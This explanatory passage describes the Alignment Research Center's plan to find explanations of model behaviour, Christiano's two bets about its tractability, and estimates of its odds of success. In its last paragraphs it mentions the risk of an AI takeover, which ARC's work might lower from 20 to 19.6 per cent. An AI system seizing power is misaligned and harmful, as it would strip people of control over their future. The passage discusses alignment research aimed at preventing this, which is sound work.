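The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognised early on that finding explanations might take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this a natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because ARC had no simple intuitive reason to expect the search to be tractable.

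In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano describes the plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. He argues that when a computational experiment has given a surprising result, people have in essentially every case eventually understood it well enough for their calculations to roughly match it.

Christiano's other bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, though he gives this a less than even chance. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and he hopes it can also find the explanations.

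The history of mathematics is weaker evidence for the second bet than for the first. Mathematicians may be more likely to remember the phenomena they explained than the ones they gave up on. Explanations have also sometimes taken far longer to find than the phenomena. Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. This is easy to check for small numbers, but Euler's argument for it came more than a century later.

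Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain models trained on real-world data automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

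Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while he puts it at about zero. These are all personal judgements. Christiano still considers the work worth doing, because success would greatly reduce the risk and few other projects would help if existing alignment methods stopped working.
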